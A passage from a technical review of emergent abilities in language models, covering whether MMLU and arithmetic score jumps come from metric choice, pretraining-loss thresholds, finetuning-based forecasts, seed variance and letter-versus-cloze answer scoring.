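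The most literal reading is that models below the threshold lack the ability, which is hardest to defend for models near the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a version of Google's T5 model with extra training on other question-answering datasets. The largest version, with 11 billion parameters, scored 48.9% on MMLU. Wei and colleagues put the training compute of T5 11B at $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. That is about a tenth of the compute of the largest GPT-3, which scored 43.9%, and not much more than that of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which scored 26.0%. So a model with that much pretraining compute can do far better than guess. The smallest UnifiedQA, with 60 million parameters, scored about 29.3%. That is only about four points above chance, so it may still be roughly right to say that models that small lack the ability.

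UnifiedQA is weaker evidence that GPT-3 13B knew the answers but could not show it. Its base model, T5, was trained on different text with a different objective, and the extra training may have taught UnifiedQA some facts as well as how to answer questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also graded the two differently, matching UnifiedQA's written output to the options but requiring GPT-3 to give the right letter a higher probability than the others. Still, a 23-point difference between models of similar size and compute shows that a score near chance can depend heavily on the test's format and the model's prior training. Other researchers went further in 2023 and claimed that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, and argued that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation because the pattern also appears on multiple-choice tests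 such as MMLU, where partial credit is not an issue.

Whether anyone could have forecast the rise depends on which small models they had. GPT-3's three smaller models all scored within about a point of 25%, so they show no trend to extend, while Gopher's three show a faint one. A sigmoid fitted to the three small Gopher models, again with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, and with each score weighted by its precision, predicts about 47% for the 280-billion-parameter model. The uncertainty range is roughly 35% to 65%, even assuming that the sigmoid is the right curve. The actual score was 60.0%. The small Gopher models would have been enough to predict a large rise but not its size, and a forecaster who treated a score of 29.5% as guessing would have missed the rise altogether.

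In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any system would reach by given dates, rather than the score at a given amount of compute. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Gopher passed the first figure in December 2021, and Chinchilla passed the second in March 2022, fifteen months early, with 67.6%. The forecasters had to guess how much compute developers would use, how well they would use it, and how scores respond to compute. Chinchilla outscored Gopher because of a better training recipe rather than more compute, so a curve of score against compute would not have predicted its lead.

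## The argument that the jump comes from the metric

Wei and colleagues had seen small models improve on a task while their accuracy stayed flat, but could not explain why accuracy later rose so sharply. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rise comes from how the task is scored. They dispute only that the change is sudden and unpredictable, and only for some of the reported cases. They say language models may still have emergent abilities.

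### From smooth errors to a sharp score

The argument starts from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. The probability that a model gets any one token of an answer right should then rise smoothly too. Researchers usually report a score calculated from that probability instead, often exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. Exact match gives a point only if every token of the answer is right, and multiple-choice accuracy gives a point only if the right option is the most probable one. Either calculation can turn a steady gain into a jump. A small test exaggerates the jump, because a model with an accuracy of 0.1% will usually get none of 100 questions right and seem to have no ability. Testing only a few large models, as in the exam evidence, exaggerates it further.

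As an illustration, Schaeffer and colleagues let the loss per token fall as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The probability of getting a token right is then

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

with $c$ positive and $\alpha$ negative. If an answer has $L$ tokens, and an error on one token makes an error on the next no more likely,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L}$$

If token errors are independent, a model that gets 70% of tokens right produces a perfect five-token answer 17% of the time, and one that gets 90% right does so 59% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent, but curves calculated this way look like the published ones.

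In the table below, the loss per token falls 2.5-fold with every tenfold increase in parameters.

| Relative model size | Loss per token (nats) | Correct tokens | Perfect five-token answers | Wrong tokens out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 8.2% | 0.0004% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 36.8% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67.0% | 13.5% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 85.2% | 44.9% | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.064 | 93.8% | 72.6% | 0.3 |

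The last column improves from the start, while the column before it looks flat for the first two models. On a test of 100 questions, the second model would score zero about half the time, even though it gets more than a third of its tokens right.

If the loss follows a power law, however, raising $p$ to the power $L$ delays the rise without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. It multiplies the loss by $L$, which has the same effect as making every model smaller by a fixed factor. With the numbers in the table, the curve for five-token answers is the curve for one-token answers moved to the right by a factor of 57 in model size, so its flat start falls among models that researchers test. (If $p$ followed a sigmoid instead, five tokens would make the steepest part of the rise about a third steeper.) Krajewski and colleagues fit the same formula to exam scores, with $L$ absorbed into their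 constant $A$.

### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Exact-match scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. They rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and found that the models improved steadily with size.

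They also generated more test questions, and found that even the smallest models got some sums exactly right, more often than chance would allow. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts. This is good evidence that the small models had a weak version of the skill, but weaker evidence that the improvement is smooth, since they tested no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

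Next they turned to BIG-Bench, which has 39 preferred metrics. Using a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, they found emergence under only four of the 39, and over 92% of the cases fell under exact match or multiple-choice accuracy. If the jumps came from the models, they reasoned, they should appear under any reasonable metric. The 92% means little without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics in the first place. They add that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, some combinations will look like jumps by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million. The product is closer to 90,000, which is still plenty.)

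"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests this more directly by rescoring the same outputs, which was possible for LaMDA because its BIG-Bench outputs were public. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, the jumps disappeared when accuracy was replaced with the Brier score. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gives the options and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better.

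The Brier score can improve without any gain in knowledge, though, as the cross-entropy on Wei and colleagues' choice tasks could. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calculates that on MMLU, always putting 100% on A gives an average Brier score of 1.5, and always putting 25% on each letter gives 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge. Du and colleagues also calculated the equivalent baselines for the four LaMDA tasks, assuming that the published scores are averages over the options, and found that only the largest model did better than guessing. So the smooth Brier curves do not show that the smaller LaMDA models knew any of the answers, and with only one model above the baseline, they cannot show whether the knowledge came gradually.

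In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But for particular cut-offs, the share of photographs with an error below the cut-off rose sharply. Networks that classify handwritten characters improved smoothly on single images, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they had to classify several images in a row correctly to score a point. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump from smooth progress, but not that it did so in any particular language-model result.

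### When the answer is one letter

An MMLU answer is a single letter, so $L = 1$ and $p^L = p$. Schaeffer and colleagues print the published MMLU curve beside their handwriting result, and the two look alike. But the handwriting jump came from requiring three correct answers in a row, while MMLU scores each question separately.

That leaves the cut-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes a right-or-wrong benchmark as

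$$A_s = \mathbb{P}\{Z_s > \tau\}$$

where $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of scale $s$ and $\tau$ is the cut-off. On an exam question, $Z_s$ can be the lead of the correct letter over the most probable wrong one, with $\tau = 0$. The grade on that question changes abruptly, as soon as the correct letter takes the lead.

The exam score can jump even if the probability of the correct answer rises smoothly with compute. Suppose a very small model gets 250 of 1,000 four-option questions right by luck, and larger models get those right too. On each of the other 750, the small model gives another letter a higher probability than the correct one, and the gap narrows steadily as compute grows until the correct letter overtakes. This happens at a different amount of compute for each question, and the shape of the score curve depends on how those amounts are spread.

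| Training compute (FLOP) | Crossings spread evenly from 10^21 to 10^25 | Crossings in a bell curve around 10^23 | All crossings between 10^22.95 and 10^23.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 25.0% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| 10^22 | 43.8% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| 10^23 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10^24 | 81.3% | 93.2% | 100% |
| 10^25 | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |

(The bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.75 orders of magnitude.) All three columns use the same grading rule, and every question flips instantly. Only the last column has a jump, from 25% to 100% while compute rises by about a quarter. The pick-the-top-option rule therefore cannot make an exam score jump unless many questions also flip at nearly the same compute.

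A fixed preference for one letter could make accuracy jump suddenly. Suppose a small model gives A 40% and every other letter 20%, whatever the question, and that training multiplies the odds of the correct letter by the same factor on all questions. When that factor reaches 1.5, the average probability of the correct letter has risen from 25% to 33%, but the model still answers A every time and scores 25%. When the factor passes 2, the correct letter overtakes A on all the other questions at once, and the score jumps to 100%. In this case accuracy does not show the model's earlier progress, as Schaeffer and colleagues claim. But in a real exam the factor would surely vary between questions, and the score would rise more gradually the more it varied.

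A skill that every question needs would have a similar effect, and handling the exam format could be such a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested this on two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

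With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 copies scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better with 10%. A researcher who trained one copy of each size could have seen a large jump or a modest gain, depending on luck.

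Zhao and colleagues also found that the split did not come from the right-or-wrong scoring. The copies still fell into separate groups when they measured the loss on MMLU answers, while the loss on the training text varied smoothly from copy to copy. This supports the idea of a shared skill that a model either has or lacks. However, the experiment differs from ordinary pretraining because it measures how models relearn a format after researchers have damaged them. A grader that compared only the probabilities of A, B, C and D would also probably have scored the failing copies near 25% rather than near zero.

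### Objections and replies

Several critics point to jumps that remain when the metric changes. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei notes that cross-entropy has a large kink on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, and that some BIG-Bench metrics with partial credit still rise sharply at the same scale as accuracy. Berti and colleagues add a sudden rise in BLEU scores for French-to-English translation. BLEU compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation.

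Schaeffer and colleagues answer the BLEU example by arguing that a metric can give partial credit and still be far from linear. BLEU combines the matches for runs of one, two, three and four words, and a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. In their simulations, BLEU dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. This argument does not explain the kink in cross-entropy, though, and Du and colleagues found that MMLU scores still start flat and then rise under continuous metrics.

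Researchers still disagree about how much the metric explains. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes apparent emergence as largely vanishing under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of metric explains only some cases, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics and in per-example losses. The second view fits the evidence better, since most of the support for the first comes from tasks with long answers, where $p^L$ applies.

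Berti and colleagues also question how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump. As a first screen for BIG-Bench, before turning to the hand-labelled list, they used an emergence score. It divides the difference between the best and worst results by the typical step from one model size to the next:

$$\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\text{median}\big((y_i - y_{i-1})^2\big)}}$$

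with a minus sign if the best result comes from a smaller model than the worst. According to Berti and colleagues, the cut-off for emergence was 100. They object that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, and suggest that anything above 20 might qualify. Their example is debatable, since 5%, 10% and 20% is already a clear upward trend. But the cut-off would also miss the best-known exam results. The four GPT-3 scores on MMLU get 17, and Gopher's four get 16. The screen could not have detected the exam jumps, even under Berti and colleagues' looser rule. The 92% figure does not depend on it, because it comes from Wei's list.

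Some of their other doubts concern the arithmetic results. For the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, an answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but only one edit away from correct. Edit distance is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can add, although it can still detect progress on the digits. They also fairly point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the enlarged test on a logarithmic accuracy axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The enlarged test shows that small models can do a little arithmetic, but the large gain between the last two models remains.

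Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, argues in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, that both sides are partly right. He compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one metre. On this analogy, an exam is a long row of hurdles of different heights, and the number cleared rises steadily.

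However, Barak doesn't conclude that every jump is a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require success at several steps in sequence, and nobody may know how to break such a task into steps before a model has solved it. We could then predict a larger model's loss but not which tasks it can solve. $p^L$ therefore applies to exams too, because a one-letter answer can depend on several steps that the grader never sees. A medical question might require a diagnosis, the right drug for it and a reason to avoid that drug in this patient. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time gets all three right 34% of the time, and guessing on the rest would bring its score to about 51%. Even so, exam questions differ in the number and difficulty of their steps, which again spreads out the crossing points.

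Wei's main reply is that people want right answers. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. The same goes for exams, where a candidate gets no marks for almost choosing the right option. Exams often have a second cut-off, the pass mark. On a 200-question exam with a pass mark of 60%, a model with an expected score of 53% will pass about one time in 40, and a model with an expected score of 67% will fail about as rarely. If scores rise by 28 points per tenfold increase in compute, moving from the first model to the second takes about three times the compute. To someone who only needs to know whether the model passes, that is a fairly sudden change, even though the score climbed smoothly.

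Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, or much larger tests where accuracy is what matters. Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the score people care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any could do so for exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) that the argument about metrics does not make it possible to predict which metrics will jump or when, "so in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score followed compute more closely than accuracy did, but not closely enough to make results predictable, because it too depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options.

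## Thresholds in pretraining loss

Du and colleagues attributed part of the unpredictability to plotting scores against compute. The same compute can produce better or worse models, as it did with Gopher and Chinchilla, and Meta's LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3 175B on MMLU with less compute. They proposed plotting scores against pretraining loss instead, because loss reflects model size, the amount of text and the quality of the training recipe.

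### Equal loss, equal score

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports results from more than 30 models trained from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and training corpus, which was four parts English to one part Chinese. The 12 test tasks covered six skills in each language: recalling facts, choosing the likely continuation of an event, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams, and school maths problems. The exams were MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. The maths problems came from GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it, and the models had to write out their reasoning and the answer.

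Most of the evidence comes from three long runs. The models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters each trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the model with 32 billion parameters trained on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on all the tasks. The three runs used $2.7 \times 10^{22}$, $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ and $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ estimate. They therefore cover the gap in compute left by the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla scores, and the largest run alone has more than 30 checkpoints there.

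The scores of all three sizes lay along a single curve for each task when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against compute. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens, each to the end of its own schedule, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run is worse than a finished model trained on the same amount of text. These models fell on the same curves. A small model trained on a lot of text and a larger one trained on less therefore score about the same if their losses are equal.

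The pattern mostly held for two other families, Meta's LLaMA and the open Pythia models. Early in its training, LLaMA 65B did worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because Meta had smoothed its published curves. Neither family could be used to test the pattern on exams, because even the largest Pythia model scores at chance on MMLU and Meta did not release LLaMA's checkpoints. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides the best independent check on exams. It found that checkpoints of three sizes of OpenLLaMA, another open family, also fall on one curve of MMLU score against loss.

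### The corner at 2.2

On eight of the 12 tasks, scores rose from the start as loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval and both versions of GSM8K, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually. None of the 28 smaller models scored clearly above chance on these four tasks. They used at most about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which agrees with the roughly $10^{22}$ that Wei and colleagues gave for models that only guess.

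Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If 0 stands for chance, the score as a function of the loss $L$ is

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as $L$ falls. This describes a corner in the curve, and the score need not jump there. For a fixed amount of text, loss falls smoothly as models get larger, so a threshold in loss also appears as a threshold in model size.

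To check whether right-or-wrong scoring caused the corner in the accuracy curve, they rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Like accuracy, both beat chance only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The probability result matters most, because if a fixed preference for one letter had been hiding much progress, the probability of the correct answer would have risen above chance well before accuracy did.

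The Brier score did fall above the threshold, but not below 0.75, the baseline for giving every letter 25%. Becoming less sure of a favourite letter is enough to produce such a fall. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that gives the letters the same probabilities $p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D$ on every question has an average Brier score of

$$0.5 + p_A^2 + p_B^2 + p_C^2 + p_D^2$$

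On four-choice questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, a model that always assigns 70% probability to A and 10% to each other letter has a Brier score of 1.02. If further training changes these probabilities to 40% and 20%, its score falls to 0.78, although it still answers A every time.

Very small models often pick the same letter for every question. In *A Night at the LLM Zoo* (2026), 435 such models answered 2,000 MMLU questions, and all scored within five questions of 24.2%. Scores from random guessing would vary much more, with a standard error of about 19 questions. The models' probabilities differed on every question, but their favourite letter never changed. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show which of them is better, and a flat accuracy curve for models like these is weak evidence that they are learning nothing.

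### Whether 2.2 carries over to other models

The loss is an average per token, so its value depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a model's total loss on a 1,000-byte passage is 550 nats. The loss is 2.2 nats per token if the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and 2.5 if it splits it into 220, though the predictions are equally good. Dividing by bytes instead removes this effect, giving 0.55 nats per byte in both cases.

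The training text is a bigger problem. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used over 6,000 checkpoints to compare models' loss on ordinary text with their loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks, including MMLU. Changing the tokenizer usually made little difference once they measured loss per byte, and so did changing the size of the model or even replacing the usual transformer with a different architecture, Mamba. Changing the training text moved the whole curve. This supports the claim that models of different sizes share a curve, but it also means that each corpus has its own. (Their results concern loss on the answers, which can improve while accuracy does not. One Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge fell along the expected curve although its accuracy never beat chance.)

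The MMLU threshold itself also differs between the two versions of OpenLLaMA, which differ only in their training text. Because their training losses are not comparable, Snell and colleagues measured both versions' loss on C4, a public collection of web text. Version 2 began to score above chance at a higher C4 loss than version 1. Du and colleagues had suggested measuring every model's loss on the same public text as a remedy, but here it did not produce a common threshold.

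The choice of public text can also change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two corpora and found that the better corpus for CoQA, a question-answering task, depended on whether they measured loss on C4 or on program code. They also plotted two research groups' MMLU scores against loss on C4. Both sets rose as loss fell, but the shape of the rise and the amount of noise differed greatly.

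GPT-3 is a rougher test of whether the 2.2 threshold is universal. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula puts the losses of its three smaller models just below 2.2, yet they scored at chance. Since the formula describes models trained on different text, the mismatch is best read as another sign that the threshold is specific to Du and colleagues' corpus.

A simplified model in *From Approximation to Emergence* shows why the threshold might be the same for models of every size but differ between corpora. In it, a language model learns separate skills in order, from the most to the least often needed, and its loss is the total frequency of the skills it still lacks. If the $i$-th most common skill has frequency $1/(i(i+1))$, a language model with the first $n$ skills has a loss of $1/(n+1)$. It learns the ninth skill all at once, but its loss falls only from 0.111 to 0.100. Every language model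 with a loss of 0.100 has the same nine skills, whatever its size. If the ninth skill is the fourth most common in another corpus, models trained on that corpus learn it as their loss falls from 0.25 to 0.20.

Nobody has derived the threshold of 2.2 from a theory, but *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) gives a reason to expect some threshold. It assumes that each piece of text draws on a few randomly chosen skills. Under this assumption, a model that makes errors on few texts cannot be bad at many skills. Improvement on tasks therefore appears only once the loss has fallen far enough, but the argument does not determine how far that is for a real corpus.

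Du and colleagues read the threshold off their plots, but a smooth curve could appear to have a similar threshold. The table below assumes that MMLU scores follow the sigmoid fitted earlier to the Gopher models, with a slope of 1.6 and a midpoint of $10^{23.8}$ FLOP, and that loss follows Hoffmann and colleagues' formula at the best mix of model size and data.

| Loss (nats) | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
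|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 10^20.7 | 26% |
| 2.3 | 10^21.1 | 26% |
| 2.2 | 10^21.7 | 27% |
| 2.1 | 10^22.3 | 31% |
| 2.0 | 10^23.1 | 44% |
| 1.9 | 10^24.2 | 75% |

This curve has no corner, but on a plot, scores would probably appear to rise above chance at a loss of about 2.2. Plotting against loss rather than compute makes the rise look sharper, because each further reduction of 0.1 nats takes more compute than the last. Careful measurement on all of MMLU could distinguish 27% from 25%, so checkpoints with losses just above the threshold could show whether the corner is real, which a plot spanning the whole range from 25% upwards can't.

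### One threshold for exams and word problems

The four tasks whose scores start flat seem to have little in common. Two are multiple-choice exams in different languages, and two are maths problems with written answers. A shared threshold would be easy to explain if all four needed one skill that appears when the loss reaches 2.2.

Matching an answer to its letter cannot be that skill, because GSM8K is not multiple choice. It also doesn't explain why scores rose from the start on RACE, a reading comprehension test that is multiple choice and was also given with worked examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suggest that RACE behaves differently because it is easier. It supplies the article that contains the answer, whereas MMLU and C-Eval need broad knowledge and GSM8K needs several steps of reasoning. They did not test this, and difficulty alone does not explain why four hard tasks should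 start to improve together. RACE is also not always easy, since the Gopher models stayed near chance on its high-school questions until somewhere between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters.

The agreement may also be looser than it looks. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 nats around 2.2 takes nearly four times the compute, so two tasks could both have a threshold of "about 2.2" even if one needs three times as much compute as the other.

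Other models give some evidence of separate thresholds. Snell and colleagues' fit for OpenLLaMA put the GSM8K threshold within the range of losses that the 3-billion-parameter model reached in training, and the MMLU threshold beyond it. The difference rests on GSM8K scores under 3%, so it is only suggestive. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), small transformers of different sizes learned a synthetic prediction task. With one exception, models of all sizes gained a given ability at about the same loss, but one ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just over 0.1. This supports the claim that size does not matter, but not the claim that several abilities share a threshold, and the evidence for a common skill is weak.

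### Predicting the threshold from weaker models

If every available model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way to create one by finetuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task. They finetuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model on different numbers of examples, often as few as several hundred. The tuned models left chance at a higher loss than the untuned ones, and more examples moved the threshold further. They described the threshold $E$ as a function of the number of examples $D$:

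$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

with $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ fitted to the data. Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives a forecast of the threshold for untuned models. They checked the forecast against OpenLLaMA's 7-billion and 13-billion models.

The method worked on MMLU, GSM8K and two language tests, with errors below 0.1 nats when it used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints. On MMLU, the earliest model above chance had used about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and checkpoints with about a quarter of that compute were enough for a successful forecast. The fraction was similar on GSM8K but about half on the other two tests. Removing one more MMLU checkpoint raised the error from 0.08 to 0.66 nats.

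These forecasts are less precise when converted from loss to compute. Around a loss of 2.2, an error of 0.08 nats corresponds to roughly a threefold error in compute by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which is not much smaller than how far ahead in compute the forecasts reach. Still, a forecaster with only chance-level scores would otherwise have no basis for a prediction. Snell and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA 2 would start to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. Nobody can check this yet, because the largest version has 70 billion.

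The finetuning results also show that a model scoring at chance is not necessarily far from passing. Updating a tiny fraction of the model's parameters moved the MMLU threshold about as much as updating all of them, but adding worked examples to the prompt did not move it. Snell and colleagues could not say whether finetuning teaches a new ability or brings out one the model already has, such as knowledge it could not express in the answer format. They also confirmed that untuned models' MMLU scores rise abruptly above chance under a continuous metric based on log-probabilities, which strengthens Du and colleagues' evidence.

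### Differences between training runs

Zhao and colleagues also studied the role of luck in models trained from scratch. At each size, they trained 200 copies of a small model, differing only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. Below a minimum size, every copy failed. Just above it, some copies failed and others mostly succeeded. The share that succeeded then grew gradually with size, so the average score rose fairly smoothly while the most common score jumped. The split remained when they replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous metric, the model's highest loss on any token of the answer.

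In their MMLU experiment, partly reset copies of Qwen models with almost the same loss on the training text could get quite different exam scores, which is a problem for the rule that equal loss gives equal scores. This may matter less in ordinary pretraining. Scores in Du and colleagues' three long runs all rose above chance at about the same loss, as did those of OpenLLaMA's two larger models. Large differences between seeds would have made those loss values vary more.

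Two other studies follow single skills much simpler than an exam. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses ten copies of each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the smallest copies never learned to continue a repeated sequence. All the copies with 160 million or more parameters did, the larger ones sooner on average. The models succeeded when they learned which earlier tokens to attend to. When the researchers copied those attention patterns into a checkpoint from just before accuracy jumped, it could do most of the task.

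*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tries to predict, for each seed, when a model will develop induction heads, the parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. A signal inside the network appeared a median of 975 training steps in advance. A rule based on loss ranked the seeds equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so for this skill the loss is mainly useful for marking when the change happens.

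Neither study measured exam scores. If models learn separate skills at random times, the variation should largely cancel out over thousands of questions, unless many of them depend on the same skill learned late. Their results can't show whether that is true of MMLU.

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. Partway through training, the average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curve had no unusual features. They take this as evidence of a real reorganisation inside the model, but a correct word requires several correct characters in a row, so smooth improvement per character could produce much the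 same rise. The result shows that a model's output can change noticeably without a visible kink in its loss, but it has no bearing on when exam scores rise above chance.

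## Knowing an answer and choosing the right letter

To answer a lettered exam question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce the letter beside it. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called the second skill symbol binding and found that language models differ greatly in it. Every MMLU question depends on symbol binding, so a model without it scores about 25% however much chemistry or law it knows. If models learn symbol binding late, their scores could stay flat at first and then rise.

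### One question in two formats

Researchers separate the two skills by asking the same question with and without answer letters. Gu and colleagues do this with an ARC Easy question about what Earth's core is mostly made of.

| | Multiple-choice formulation | Cloze formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | The question, the options "A. basalt", "B. iron", "C. magma" and "D. quartz", then "Answer:" | The question, then "Answer:" |
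| Probabilities the grader compares | Those of the tokens A, B, C and D | Those of the texts "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" |
| Correct if | B is the most probable letter | "iron" ranks first |

The cloze formulation needs no symbol binding, and it is close to what the model does in pretraining. Its drawback is that answers differ in length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks with every token, and a plain comparison favours short answers. Graders correct for this in several ways. For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, they may use the plain log-probability or one of three adjusted scores:

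$$\ln P(a \mid q), \qquad \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{tokens in } a}, \qquad \frac{\ln P(a \mid q)}{\text{characters in } a}, \qquad \ln\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a \mid u)}$$

Here $u$ is the prompt "Answer:" with no question before it, so the last score measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

Suppose a model gives "quartz" a log-probability of −4 and "molten iron and nickel" −6. "Quartz" wins on plain log-probability, but dividing by the number of characters (7 and 23, counting the space in front) gives −0.57 and −0.26, so the longer answer wins. If the two texts have log-probabilities of −9 and −15 after the bare prompt, subtracting these from the original values gives 5 and 9, and the longer answer wins again. Gu and colleagues divide by characters on MMLU. Across their 15 models, this came within 0.4 points on average of the best method for each model.

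Cloze scoring also cannot sensibly handle "none of the above" or questions that require comparing the options, even with adjustments, because the model is never given the options together.

### Letter scores and cloze scores

Gu and colleagues followed both scores on MMLU's validation questions while OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was in training. Early on, the cloze score was already informative while the letter score stayed at chance. The letter score began to rise after about 400 billion tokens and later went well past the cloze score, which levelled off. With 7 billion parameters, that point corresponds to

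$$C \approx 6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is less than twice the $10^{22}$ FLOP that Wei and Tay gave in 2022 as the point where MMLU scores rise above chance. The agreement is encouraging, but it is based on a single training run.

Other models show that the point is not fixed. *OPEN-1B* (2026) gives a letter score of 26.9% on MMLU for OLMo 2 1B after 4 trillion tokens. Counting one billion parameters, that is about $2.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, more than OLMo-7B-0424 had used when its letter score began to rise. (A threshold in loss fits this pair better, since the formula from Hoffmann and colleagues gives the smaller model a loss of 2.17 and the larger one 2.10.)

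The finished models that Gu and colleagues compared fall into two groups. The table shows eight of the 15, all base models tested with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, cloze | ARC Easy, letters | ARC Easy, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 26.5% | 31.1% | 24.0% | 63.4% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 25.4% | 37.7% | 24.9% | 72.6% |
| OLMo-7B | 28.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 78.9% |
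| Falcon-7B | 28.0% | 42.1% | 25.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.2% | 44.4% | 70.6% | 84.0% |
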